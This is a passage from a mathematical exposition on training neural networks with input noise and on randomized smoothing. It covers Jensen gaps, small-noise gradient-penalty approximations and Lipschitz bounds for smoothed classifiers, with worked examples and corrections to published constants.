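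The error in step 3 can be positive or negative. With ten classes, suppose the correct class gets probability 0.4 on every noisy copy and no other class gets more than 0.1. The base classifier is then always right, but the softmax average is only 0.4. If the correct class instead gets 0.49 on every copy and another class gets 0.51, the classifier is always wrong, yet the softmax average is higher, at 0.49.

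Cohen and colleagues also claim slightly more than the inequality supports when they write that minimising the noisy cross-entropy will maximise the softmax objective from step 3. Minimising it raises a lower bound on that objective, and the bound and the objective can rank networks differently. Suppose network A gives the correct class probability 0.8 on every noisy copy, while network B gives it probability 1 on 90% of copies and 0.001 on the rest. B has the higher average probability, 0.90 against 0.80, but A has the lower noisy loss, 0.22 against 0.69. A is also better by the original goal in step 1, since it classifies every copy correctly and B only 90% of them. In this example, the noisy loss tracks the vote better than the softmax objective does, although that objective was meant to connect the two.

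A short argument gets from the noisy loss to the vote without any approximation. When the base classifier gets a noisy copy wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the correct one, so p_y ≤ ½ and the loss on that copy is at least log 2. The other losses are not negative, so L is at least log 2 times the share of wrong copies:

P(base classifier wrong at x+ε) ≤ L/log 2.

At L = 0.2, the network classifies at least 71% of noisy copies correctly. Below L = (log 2)/2 ≈ 0.35, the correct class has a majority of the votes, so the voted prediction is right. The certified radius grows with the correct class's share of the votes, so a noisy loss below this threshold also guarantees a positive radius.

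### Error rates and the factor of two

The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, is a step function of the vote share. It is not convex, so Jensen's inequality fails for it, and voting can make a classifier much better or much worse. Suppose there are two classes and the base classifier is right on 49% of noisy copies of every input. Its error rate under noise is 51%, but the vote is wrong every time. If it is right on 51% of copies instead, its error rate is 49% and the vote is always right.

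It can't do more than double the error rate, however. Let q(x) be the probability that the base classifier is wrong on a noisy copy of x. If the vote goes to a wrong class, that class has at least as many votes as the correct one, so q(x) ≥ ½. The vote's 0–1 loss at x is therefore at most 2q(x), because 2q(x) is at least 1 whenever the vote is wrong and at least 0 otherwise. Averaging over examples gives

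error of the smoothed classifier ≤ 2 × error of the base classifier under noise.

No smaller factor works in general, since the 49% case can be pushed as close to 50% as desired.

The bound is pessimistic when the base classifier's mistakes are spread evenly over the examples. If q has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1 across examples, the factor of two allows an error rate of up to 40%. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits the share of examples with q ≥ ½ to v/(v + (½ − q̄)²), where q̄ is the mean of q and v its variance. Here that is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 10%. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, describe a line of research on weighted majority votes that also uses the mean and variance of the error.

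### How large the gap can be

Jensen's inequality gives the sign of the gap but not its size. An upper limit follows if the loss is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to the output changes by at most β times the change in the output. Such a loss never rises far above its tangent:

ℓ(u, y) ≤ ℓ(u₀, y) + ∇ℓ(u₀, y)·(u − u₀) + (β/2)‖u − u₀‖².

Setting u₀ = f_σ(x) and u = f(x+ε) and averaging removes the linear term, as before. The result is

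Jensen gap ≤ (β/2) Var f(x+ε).

Squared loss has β = 2, and the bound is an equality. Cross-entropy has β = ½ as a function of the logits, so its gap is at most a quarter of the total variance of the logits. It has no finite β as a function of the probability p, because the second derivative of −log p is 1/p², which grows without limit as p approaches zero. But 1/p² is at least 1 for any probability, so the gap for averaged probabilities is at least half the variance of p_y.

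The Gaussian Poincaré inequality bounds the variance in turn, using the network's slopes:

Var f(x+ε) ≤ σ² E‖∇f(x+ε)‖².

Its proof uses the heat flow behind the Weierstrass transform. Let P_t be Gaussian smoothing with variance t, so that P_t f solves the heat equation with rate ½Δ. Define h_t = P_{σ²−t} f and φ(t) = P_t(h_t²)(x). At t = 0, all the smoothing happens before the squaring, and φ equals f_σ(x)². At t = σ² it all happens afterwards, and φ equals E f(x+ε)². The variance is therefore φ(σ²) − φ(0). Differentiating gives

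φ′(t) = P_t(½Δ(h_t²) − h_tΔh_t) = P_t‖∇h_t‖²,

because ½Δ(h²) = hΔh + ‖∇h‖². The gradient of h_t is the smoothed gradient of f, so Jensen's inequality gives ‖∇h_t‖² ≤ P_{σ²−t}‖∇f‖². The two smoothings, with variances t and σ² − t, combine into one with variance σ². Hence φ′(t) ≤ E‖∇f(x+ε)‖² throughout, and integrating from 0 to σ² completes the proof.

Together, the two bounds limit the gap for a single output to (βσ²/2) E‖∇f(x+ε)‖². This limit holds at every noise level, but it uses the squared gradient norm averaged over noisy inputs rather than its value at x. It applies to ReLU networks because they have a gradient almost everywhere. The Poincaré inequality holds with equality for a linear function, whose variance is σ²‖θ‖².

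Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove a more elementary bound: a function with Lipschitz constant K multiplies the total variance of its input by at most K². Gaussian noise in d dimensions has total variance dσ², so Var f(x+ε) ≤ K²dσ². For a single output, the Poincaré inequality uses the Gaussian structure to give K²σ², which is smaller by a factor of d.

### The same kind of gap for noise in the weights

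Lemire Paquin and colleagues study noise added to the weights instead of the input. They start from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the loss on unseen data for a predictor whose weights are drawn at random. In practice people usually deploy one fixed set of weights, so they work out how replacing the random weights with their mean affects the loss.

The comparison is therefore between the average loss under weight noise and the loss of the network at its mean weights. For input noise, the counterpart of the mean weights is the clean input, so the analogous comparison is with f(x) and not with f_σ(x). The paper's bound has an extra term for this reason. Written for input noise, it becomes

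|E ℓ(f(x+ε), y) − ℓ(f(x), y)| ≤ K‖f(x) − f_σ(x)‖ + (β/2) Var f(x+ε),

where K is now the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the output. The variance term is the same as before. The other term measures how far smoothing moves the output, and the absolute value is necessary because the clean loss can be above or below the noisy loss.

For a linear classifier Wx with C classes and weight noise of standard deviation σ, the gap is at most (β/2)σ²C‖x‖². With input noise, it is at most (β/2)σ²‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The bound therefore depends on the size of the inputs for weight noise and on the size of the weights for input noise. For deeper networks, Lemire Paquin and colleagues obtain bounds that multiply the norms of successive layers. These bounds require smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and can become very large in deep networks.

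### A ripple that smoothing hides

Take f(x) = 0.1 sin(50x) with noise level σ = 0.1, and suppose the correct label is 0 everywhere. Smoothing multiplies the amplitude by exp(−σ²·50²/2) = exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004. The smoothed network is flat for all practical purposes, and its squared loss is below 10⁻¹². The noisy loss is

E 0.01 sin²(50x + 50ε) ≈ 0.005,

because the noise spreads the sine over several full periods and the average of sin² over a period is ½. Almost all of the 0.005 is Jensen gap.

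Removing this ripple would have practically no effect on the smoothed network's loss, but it would lower the noisy loss, which noise training minimizes, by 0.005 at every input. In this case, the gap between the two losses is the only part of the noise-training objective that penalizes roughness in the base network.

The Poincaré bound is loose here. The slope of f is 5 cos(50x), whose square averages 12.5, so the bound is 0.01 × 12.5 = 0.125, 25 times the true variance. For a fast ripple, the output's range gives a tighter bound, since a quantity between −0.1 and 0.1 has a variance of at most 0.01.

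The gap is also a poor guide to the steepest slope. The function 0.001 sin(5000x) has the same maximum slope as 0.1 sin(50x), but its noisy loss is only 0.0000005. Once a ripple's wavelength is short compared with the noise's standard deviation, the gap depends on the ripple's height and barely on its frequency.

### Averaging several predictions before taking the loss

Averaging m noisy predictions and then taking the loss gives an objective between the noisy loss and the smoothed network's loss. For cross-entropy with averaged probabilities, it is

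L_m = E[−log((p_y(x+ε₁) + … + p_y(x+ε_m))/m)],

with independent noise draws. L₁ is the noisy loss, and

L₁ ≥ L₂ ≥ L₃ ≥ … ≥ −log E p_y(x+ε).

Leaving out each of m + 1 predictions in turn gives m + 1 averages of m predictions each, and the mean of these averages is the average of all m + 1 predictions. Jensen's inequality then gives L_{m+1} ≤ L_m. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) uses a similar argument with random subsets for generative models, and proves that the bound converges to the exact value under a boundedness condition.

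With squared loss, the gap after averaging m outputs is exactly Var f(x+ε)/m. For cross-entropy, Domke and Sheldon (2018), in *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference*, prove a general result which here says that the gap approaches

Var p_y(x+ε) / (2m (E p_y(x+ε))²)

as m grows. Their conditions hold if, for example, p_y never falls below some positive number. In the table's second row, where the correct class gets 0.01 or 0.4, the exact gap is 1.18 for m = 1, 0.59 for m = 2 and 0.07 for m = 8. The formula gives 0.45, 0.23 and 0.06, so it is far too low at first but reasonable by m = 8.

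Using more noisy copies in a training step does not tighten the bound if each copy has its own loss. Averaging those losses, as Salman and colleagues do in their weight updates, only gives a lower-variance estimate of L₁.

Noh, You and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks by Noise*, trained networks on the tighter bound. The gradient of −log of an average is a weighted average of the gradients for the individual draws, where each draw's weight is its share of the total correct-class probability:

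w_k = p_y(x+ε_k) / Σⱼ p_y(x+ε_j).

Ordinary noise training weights all noise draws equally, whereas the tighter bound gives less weight to draws on which the network does badly. A few bad draws therefore raise the loss less than they would in ordinary training.

The experiments used dropout in the hidden layers, not Gaussian input noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the test error of a wide residual network fell from 3.88% with one draw per example to 3.55% with eight. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 19.12% to 17.63%. Extra computation alone does not explain the gains, because training four times as long with one draw raised the errors to 4.48% and 20.70%. At test time Noh and colleagues ran each network once, without random dropout, so the gains did not come from averaging many runs.

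Nabarro and colleagues later compared the two kinds of averaging on image classifiers trained with random crops and flips. To keep the computation equal, they divided the number of passes through the data by the number of copies. When the classifier also averaged over ten transformed copies at test time, using more copies in training clearly helped on CIFAR-100, while on CIFAR-10 the gains were small and stopped at two copies. Results on pictures of clothing were mixed. In a separate test of a trained network on CIFAR-10, the bound improved markedly from one copy to two and levelled off at about eight.

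The choice of average mattered most for networks tested on only the original image. Their performance fell sharply as the number of training copies grew if training had averaged logits, but not if it had averaged probabilities. Nabarro and colleagues explain this by what each objective requires of the base network. An average of probabilities can be close to 1 only if nearly all of them are, so a low loss still requires the base network to be right on nearly every copy. With averaged logits, one very confident prediction can outweigh several wrong ones, so the average can be accurate even when the base network is unreliable on any single input.

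## Small-noise approximations: noise as a penalty on gradients

The best-known derivation of the gradient penalty is Bishop's, for squared loss. For a network with one output, expand f around a clean input x:

f(x+ε) ≈ f + ∇f·ε + ½ εᵀHε,

where f, its gradient ∇f and its matrix of second derivatives H are all taken at x. Subtracting y, squaring, and keeping terms with at most two factors of noise gives

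(f−y)² + 2(f−y)∇f·ε + (∇f·ε)² + (f−y)εᵀHε.

The second term averages to zero. The noise coordinates are independent with variance σ², so (∇f·ε)² averages to σ²‖∇f‖² and εᵀHε averages to σ²Δf, since the diagonal of H sums to the Laplacian. The result is

E (f(x+ε) − y)² ≈ (f−y)² + σ²(‖∇f‖² + (f−y)Δf).

For smooth networks, the error of the small-noise approximation is of order σ⁴. The gradient term approximates the variance of the output under noise. The Laplacian term approximates the change in loss from replacing f with the smoothed output, which is roughly f + (σ²/2)Δf.

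The gradient term is never negative, but the Laplacian term can have either sign. If the output is too low at a point where f curves upwards, smoothing raises the output towards the label and the loss falls. Bishop pointed out that a penalty containing this term has no lower bound, which makes it unsuitable for direct minimisation.

Published versions of the formula have different constants, partly because of convention. Bishop uses ½(f−y)² as the loss, which halves the whole penalty. But his article also has an extra ½ in front of (f−y)Δf, and *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) repeats it. The function f(x) = x² at x = 1 with label 0 shows that this extra ½ is wrong. The exact noisy loss is E(1+ε)⁴ = 1 + 6σ² + 3σ⁴. Here ‖∇f‖² = 4 and (f−y)Δf = 2, so the formula above gives the correct 6σ², while the extra ½ would give 5σ². Bishop's technical report *Regularization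 and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995) has the right coefficient. The error doesn't affect either paper's main argument, because both later drop the Laplacian term.

### When the Laplacian term drops out

The term (f−y)Δf is zero wherever the network's output equals the label. Bishop showed that it can also be neglected when labels are noisy and no function matches them all. Let m(x) be the average label for input x. Averaging over the labels turns the term into (f−m)Δf. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, m minimises the clean squared loss, and adding input noise moves the minimum by an amount of order σ². At the new minimum, f−m is of order σ², so σ²(f−m)Δf is of order σ⁴, which the approximation ignores. The remaining term, σ²‖∇f‖², is a Tikhonov-type gradient penalty.

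Outside these two cases, the Laplacian term is of the same order in σ as the gradient term. The technical report criticises Reed, Marks and Oh for arbitrarily discarding the second derivatives in a similar analysis.

Bishop concluded that training with noise and training with the gradient penalty have the same minimiser to order σ². That is too strong. A term can be zero at a point and still have a slope there, and the slope shifts the minimum. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over many periods of a sine wave, the labels are sin(ωx), and the network is a·sin(ωx) with a single trainable weight a. The average noisy loss is

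(a² + 1)/2 − a·exp(−σ²ω²/2),

and its minimum is at a = exp(−σ²ω²/2), or about 1 − σ²ω²/2. The clean loss plus the gradient penalty is (a−1)²/2 + σ²ω²a²/2, which has its minimum at a = 1/(1+σ²ω²), or about 1 − σ²ω². The penalty shrinks the wave twice as much as the noise does. With σω = 0.3, noise gives a = 0.956 and the penalty gives 0.917. Putting the Laplacian term back gives 0.955.

The gradient penalty approximates the effect of noise more accurately when many networks fit every training label, as is common for large networks. The Laplacian term is zero for all of them, so to leading order their noisy losses differ only through ‖∇f‖² at the training points, and the loss is lowest for the networks that are flattest around the data.

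Early in training, the network does not yet fit the labels, and the gradient penalty alone can be a poor approximation to the effect of noise. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech*, a 2026 paper on decoding speech from brain signals, gives a more general form of the condition, which is that either the network is locally linear in the directions of the noise or the gradient of the loss with respect to the output is close to zero. The approximation therefore improves as training converges. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) analyses noise and the gradient penalty separately and finds that they change the training gradient in different ways.

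Bishop preferred the explicit penalty because training with noise, using the batch methods of the time, meant copying the data set many times. His comparison of the two methods, on data from oil pipelines, used ten noisy copies of each example. He plotted only training error, so the comparison gives little information about how closely the learned functions agree.

For cross-entropy the gradient penalty depends on the network's confidence. With two classes and a single logit z, the probability p is a logistic function of z, and the penalty is

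(σ²/2) p(1−p)‖∇z‖².

The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same logit gradient adds about 25 times less to the loss when the prediction is that confident. The Laplacian term, (σ²/2)(p−y)Δz, also vanishes when the prediction matches the label.

### A parabola and a corner

Take f(x) = x² at x = 1 again, now with label 1, so that the network is exactly right and the Laplacian term is zero. The error under noise is (1+ε)² − 1 = 2ε + ε². Squaring and averaging gives an exact noisy loss of

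4σ² + 3σ⁴,

while the approximation gives 4σ². At σ = 0.1 the values are 0.0403 and 0.04. At σ = 1 they are 7 and 4, so the gradient penalty misses three sevenths of the loss. Of the missing 3σ⁴, curvature adds 2σ⁴ to the variance of the output. The other σ⁴ comes from the smoothed network, whose output is 1 + σ² instead of 1.

A ReLU fails differently, because the approximation can be wrong even for tiny σ. At its corner, x = 0, smoothing lifts the output by about 0.4σ, although the second derivative is zero on both sides. If the label is 1, the exact noisy loss at the corner is

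1 − 0.80σ + 0.5σ².

At σ = 0.1 the exact loss is 0.925, while the approximation gives 1.00 with the slope from the left and 1.01 with the slope from the right. The approximation misses a reduction proportional to σ, which no term in σ² can reproduce. If the label is 0, this reduction disappears and the exact loss is σ²/2, halfway between the approximations from the two slopes.

The error is negligible far from the corners, but the corners still affect averages over the data, even though they have zero volume. The share of inputs close enough to a corner for the noise to carry them across it is proportional to σ, and so is the lift in their output. The average lift is therefore of order σ², the same as the gradient penalty. If the input to the ReLU has density q(0) at the corner, the average lift is q(0)σ²/2. *TASTE* (2026), which describes a method for detecting inputs unlike the training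 data, notes that the Laplacian of a ReLU regression network is zero almost everywhere and leaves it out. This is correct for the derivative at a typical input, but not for an average over the data.

*Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) makes the same calculation for small changes in a network's weights. The second derivative of the averaged output equals the density at the corner, even though the second derivative is zero for almost every individual example. Replacing ReLU with Softplus, a smooth function of nearly the same shape, makes the ordinary second-order term correct.

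### How small the noise has to be

By the mid-1990s several papers had proposed replacing the noisy loss with its Taylor approximation. Grandvalet and colleagues used the heat kernel to examine where that is valid. Write g for the composite loss and let the noise variance t grow from 0 to σ². The heat equation says that the average loss changes at a rate of half its Laplacian, which gives the exact formula

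g_σ(x) − g(x) = ½ ∫₀^σ² E Δg(x + √t Z) dt,

where Z is a standard normal vector. The second-order approximation replaces the average inside the integral with Δg(x), its value at the clean input. It is accurate if Δg is nearly the same throughout the region that the noise reaches. This explains the dependence on global smoothness that Grandvalet and colleagues found.

If g has four continuous derivatives, the error is at most σ⁴/8 times the largest value of |Δ²g|. In the parabola example, g(x) = (x²−1)² has a fourth derivative of 24 everywhere, so the bound is 24σ⁴/8 = 3σ⁴, which is exactly the term missing from the approximation.

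The approximation fails for the ripple 0.1 sin(50x) from the previous section. With σ = 0.1 and label 0, the exact noisy loss is about 0.005 everywhere. The approximation gives 0.25 where the ripple crosses zero and −0.24 at its crests, even though an average of squares cannot be negative. It fails because the noise spans several periods of the ripple, and the Taylor series uses only the ripple's value and derivatives at one point.

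High dimension makes the condition harder to meet because small curvatures add up. Consider a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.25, and a network whose gradient at that image has length 1. The slope alone gives the output a standard deviation of 0.25 under noise. If the second derivative is 0.00005 in each of the 150,528 input directions, curvature shifts the average output by about the same amount. Real networks curve up in some directions and down in others, so much of this shift may cancel.

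*Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes an image-generating model to detect artefacts in tissue images, adding noise to the signal that conditions the model. Over an eightfold range of noise, the predicted penalty grows 64-fold, but the measured benefit stays flat. According to the paper, the larger noise levels are well outside the range where the small-noise approximation holds.

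### Noise in every layer

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extend the expansion to networks with Gaussian noise added to the input and to every hidden layer, but not to the output. Let σ_k be the noise level at layer k, with k = 0 for the input, and let J_k be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to that layer's activations. Their regulariser is

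R = ½ Σ_k σ_k² Tr(J_kᵀ H_L J_k),

averaged over the data, where H_L is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For the loss ½(f−y)², H_L is the identity matrix and R is half the sum of σ_k²‖J_k‖². With input noise alone, this is Bishop's gradient penalty. For cross-entropy, their working formula keeps only the diagonal of H_L. In a two-class network whose logits are negatives of each other, that halves the penalty.

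By the theorem, the average effect of the noise is R plus a remainder. The remainder includes the Laplacian terms, which are also proportional to σ², so reducing the noise does not necessarily make the remainder small compared with R, and its size has to be measured.

Camuto and colleagues compared the penalty R with the remainder in six-layer networks with 256 units per layer, using the same noise variance (0.1, 0.25, 1 or 4) at every layer. They drew 250 random initialisations and evaluated each on a batch of 32 examples, from CIFAR-10 for classification and from a set of Boston house prices for regression. To estimate the remainder, they averaged the noisy loss over 1,000 noise draws and subtracted R and the clean loss. R was larger than the remainder in every case. In ten further networks, the remainder stayed smaller in size than R for the first 100 training steps.

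The test addressed a concern from one reviewer, recorded in NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2020), that each layer could compound the higher-order effects of earlier ones. The reviewer asked for a direct comparison of the two terms and recommended acceptance after seeing the results.

Still, a ratio below 1 is a weak standard, because at 0.9 the remainder would be nearly as large as R. Results for random weights and 100 training steps also don't show how large the ratio is at the end of training, after the network has developed the slopes and curvature it needs to fit the data. Camuto and colleagues expected R to dominate partly because wide networks are nearly linear early in training. But the results they cite concern linearity in the weights, and this approximation needs near-linearity in the inputs and activations.

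They also trained convolutional networks and four-layer networks on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and found similar test losses with noise of variance 0.1 and with the explicit penalty R. In a smaller network, the total curvature of the loss with respect to the weights also changed similarly during training under both methods. These two summary curves cannot establish that the two methods follow almost the same trajectory, as the paper infers. The sceptical reviewer had also objected that such similarities might arise with any natural regulariser.

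Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*, then found that convolutional networks trained with R had consistently lower test loss on SVHN and CIFAR-10 than those trained with noise. They suggest this is because R captures only the average effect of the noise, while each step of training with noise uses a random draw. These draws produce weight updates that have a skewed distribution and are occasionally very large, which they argue pulls training away from the minima of the average loss.

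Since R is an approximation, the terms it omits could account for part of the gap. Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by averaging the loss over M noise draws at each step, which reduces the randomness without changing the expected loss. On a curve-fitting task, networks with M = 16 reached a lower training loss than networks with M = 1, so two methods with the same expected loss can train differently. Adding artificial skewed, heavy-tailed noise to the M = 16 networks' updates reproduced the M = 1 training path, but adding Gaussian noise did not.

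### High frequencies

The 2020 paper also describes R in terms of frequency. Differentiating A sin(ωx) multiplies its amplitude by ω, so its squared slope averages A²ω²/2. A gradient penalty therefore grows with the square of the frequency. Camuto and colleagues prove a general version for functions of many inputs, where the data distribution determines how the frequencies combine.

They illustrated it with six-layer ReLU networks trained on a sum of ten sine waves, sin(2πrx) with r = 5, 10, …, 50 and random shifts. The networks learned mainly low frequencies when trained with noise of variance 0.1 or with R, while the baseline networks overfitted.

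The noise in this experiment is far from small, though. Suppose a network fitted a wave of amplitude A exactly at the training points. Averaged over the positions of those points, the exact noisy squared loss from input noise is

A²(1 − exp(−σ²ω²/2)),

which never exceeds A². The gradient penalty is A²σ²ω²/2. At σ² = 0.1 that comes to about 49A² for the slowest wave and 4,900A² for the fastest. Both objectives discourage fitting these waves, so similar results are unsurprising, but the experiment does not confirm that the effect of noise grows with the square of frequency. The exact expression levels off.

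When noise is added at every layer, the penalty also counts the derivatives of later layers more often, because a layer's derivative appears in J_k for every earlier layer k. Camuto and colleagues found that in ReLU networks trained with noise, the active weights were smaller in layers closer to the output. Networks trained without noise did not show this pattern. The classifiers trained with noise were also better calibrated, meaning that their confidence was closer to their accuracy.

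### Noise along the data

Gaussian noise pushes equally in all directions, but realistic inputs may fill only a thin, curved surface inside the input space. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold. Jacobsen and colleagues project the noise onto the directions that run along it. If P is the projection matrix, the noise has covariance σ²P, and the expansion becomes

(f−y)² + σ²(‖P∇f‖² + (f−y)Tr(PH)).

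When the network fits the labels, only the gradient along the manifold remains in the penalty.

A straight step along a curved surface still ends slightly off it. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore also tried noise that follows geodesics, the locally shortest paths on the surface, and Brownian motion, which moves along the surface in many small random steps. They trained three-layer networks with 64 units per layer to learn a function on each of six surfaces in three-dimensional space. Each surface had 200 training points, except the deformed sphere, which had 40. The table gives the mean squared error relative to training without noise, with standard errors over five runs.

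| Surface | Ordinary noise | Projected noise | Geodesic noise | Brownian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 0.91 ± 0.10 | 0.98 ± 0.14 | 1.00 ± 0.16 | 1.00 ± 0.16 |
| Squeezed sphere | 1.01 ± 0.15 | 0.94 ± 0.17 | 1.01 ± 0.16 | 0.96 ± 0.18 |
| Deformed sphere | 1.08 ± 0.26 | 1.10 ± 0.23 | 1.00 ± 0.25 | 0.92 ± 0.23 |
| Bead (thick ring) | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.09 | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 0.98 ± 0.09 |
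| Onion ring (thin ring) | 1.24 ± 0.24 | 1.13 ± 0.24 | 1.10 ± 0.21 | 1.13 ± 0.18 |
| Swiss roll | 1.00 ± 0.19 | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.47 ± 0.06 | 0.46 ± 0.06 |

Only the Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet, shows a clear effect. Ordinary noise can move a point from one layer of the roll towards the next, which is close in space but far along the sheet and may have a very different label. Noise along the surface avoids this, and noise that follows the curve cuts the error by more than half. On the other five surfaces, the differences are within the uncertainty, even though each method used its best noise level. On the onion ring, every kind of noise gave a higher average error than no noise.

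These results concern accuracy on the data manifold. Geodesic and Brownian noise never sample points off the manifold, so two networks that agree on it have the same noisy loss, even if one changes steeply just outside it. This kind of penalty therefore does not directly limit sensitivity to perturbations that leave the manifold.

### Combining noise with an explicit penalty

Grandvalet and colleagues suggested in 1997 that combining input noise with a smoothness penalty might help. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) developed such a combination in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*. They were concerned that, through the Laplacian term, noise could encourage strong curvature if predictions are too high or too low on average. A penalty on the gradient at the clean training points has a different weakness, because a network can be flat at each point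 and steep right beside it.

Their solution is to evaluate the penalty λ‖∇f‖² at noisy inputs. To second order, this adds a penalty on curvature without calculating second derivatives. They give the added penalty as 2λσ²‖H‖², where ‖H‖² is the sum of the squared second derivatives, plus a term with third derivatives. The coefficient should be λσ². For f(x) = x², the average of (2(x+ε))² is 4x² + 4σ², and ‖H‖² is 4, so the noise adds λσ²‖H‖². They make a similar error in the fourth-order expansion of ordinary noise, where their curvature term for the parabola test is σ⁴ instead of 3σ⁴.

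The experiments used noise with σ = 0.1. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the test error was 1.82% for a plain network, 1.33% with noise, 1.31% with the gradient penalty and 1.19% with both. On USPS, a smaller set of digits, the figures were 5.74%, 4.85%, 4.85% and 4.6%. Noise alone and the penalty alone gave almost the same error, as the small-noise account predicts. Combining them gave a modest further gain. On MNIST, the drop from 1.31% to 1.19% is 12 of the 10,000 test images.

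## Worst-case theorems: how fast a smoothed function can change

If a network's outputs stay between 0 and 1, its Gaussian average f_σ cannot change faster than about 0.4/σ per unit of input distance. This limit holds at every input, in every direction, and for any number of input dimensions. Unlike the small-noise expansions, it is exact at any σ. The proof uses only the range of the base network's outputs, so the limit holds even if the base network is discontinuous.

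### A gradient formula without derivatives of f

In the convolution form of the smoothed network, f_σ(x) = ∫ f(z) k_σ(z−x) dz, the input x appears only in the Gaussian density, so differentiating with respect to x leaves f alone. The gradient of k_σ(z−x) with respect to x is k_σ(z−x)(z−x)/σ². Setting z = x+ε gives

∇f_σ(x) = E[ε f(x+ε)]/σ².

This is a form of Stein's lemma. If the function's outputs are bounded, the function need not be continuous. Salman and colleagues' printed integral has the opposite sign, but this error doesn't affect their result because the proof then takes absolute values. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2012) uses the same effect to minimise convex functions with kinks, which become differentiable when averaged over any noise that has a density.

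We can check this formula on the step function. The average of ε times the step's value at x + ε is σφ(x/σ), so the formula gives a slope of φ(x/σ)/σ. This matches the derivative of the smoothed step, Φ(x/σ).

Because the noise has mean zero, subtracting a constant c from f changes nothing:

∇f_σ(x) = E[ε (f(x+ε) − c)]/σ².

Yu takes c = f(x) when estimating gradients from function values alone. In the proofs below, other choices of c give sharper bounds.

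### Outputs between 0 and 1

Let u be a vector of length 1. The slope of f_σ in the direction u is E[(u·ε) f(x+ε)]/σ², and u·ε is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many coordinates x has. Salman and colleagues use the fact that |f| ≤ 1 to bound this slope by

E|u·ε|/σ² = √(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.80/σ.

Their argument also covers outputs between −1 and 1, and for that range the constant is the best possible. Smoothing a function that jumps from −1 to 1 gives 2Φ(x/σ) − 1, whose slope at the jump is 0.80/σ. Outputs between 0 and 1 have half the range, so the constant should be half as large. Taking c = ½ proves it, because |f − ½| ≤ ½:

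‖∇f_σ(x)‖ ≤ 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.40/σ.

The smoothed step reaches this slope at its boundary, so no smaller constant works for all networks.

Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, pointed out the factor of two. Their proof pairs each noise vector ε with its mirror image ε′, which has the opposite component along u. The two are equally likely, so the slope equals E[(u·ε)(f(x+ε) − f(x+ε′))]/(2σ²), and the difference between the two outputs is at most 1. They attribute the improvement to the extra assumption that f has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the argument with c = ½ shows that this assumption is unnecessary.

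At σ = 0.5 the sharp constant is 0.80, so a perturbation of length 0.1 changes a smoothed class probability by at most 0.08. At σ = 0.25 the bound is 0.16. For the whole vector of class probabilities, the constant is √2 times as large, 1/(σ√π), because a switch between two classes changes two probabilities.

The gradient formula can also be used for an attack that needs only the outputs of f. Salman and colleagues tried this on smoothed classifiers and found it weak, which they attributed to high variance. The sharp constant supports that explanation. For a hard classifier at a point where f_σ = ½, a single sample of ε f(x+ε)/σ² has a root-mean-square length of √(d/2)/σ, while the true gradient has length at most 0.4/σ. Averaging about πd samples reduces the error to the size of the largest possible gradient. This requires roughly 9,700 samples for a CIFAR-10 image and 470,000 for a 224 ×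 224 colour image, whereas the attacks in the paper used at most 128.

### Confident averages change more slowly

A slope of 0.40/σ is possible only where f_σ = ½. Among functions with f_σ(x) = p, the smoothed version is steepest in the direction u when all the output is where u·ε is largest, because the gradient formula weights each output by u·ε. The function h that achieves this is 1 when u·ε ≥ t and 0 otherwise, with t = −σΦ⁻¹(p) so that h averages to p. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, converts a probability to a number of standard deviations.

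To see that no f does better, note that

(h − f(x+ε))(u·ε − t) ≥ 0

for every ε. Above the threshold h = 1 ≥ f, and below it h = 0 ≤ f. When both sides are averaged, the term with t vanishes because h and f have the same average. Hence E[(u·ε) f(x+ε)] ≤ E[(u·ε) h], and the right-hand side works out to σφ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Dividing by σ² gives

‖∇f_σ(x)‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(f_σ(x)))/σ.

*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) states the bound in this form for σ = 1. The bound is 0.40/σ at p = 0.5, 0.18/σ at p = 0.9 and 0.027/σ at p = 0.99.

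Since φ is the derivative of Φ, the chain rule gives

∇Φ⁻¹(f_σ(x)) = ∇f_σ(x)/φ(Φ⁻¹(f_σ(x))),

and the length of the right-hand side is at most 1/σ. So **Φ⁻¹(f_σ) is 1/σ-Lipschitz**, as Salman and colleagues proved. The map Φ⁻¹ stretches the probability scale near its ends, sending 0.5 to 0, 0.9 to 1.28 and 0.99 to 2.33. On the stretched scale, one constant covers confident and unconfident predictions alike. The only exceptions are averages of exactly 0 or 1, which require f to be constant almost everywhere.

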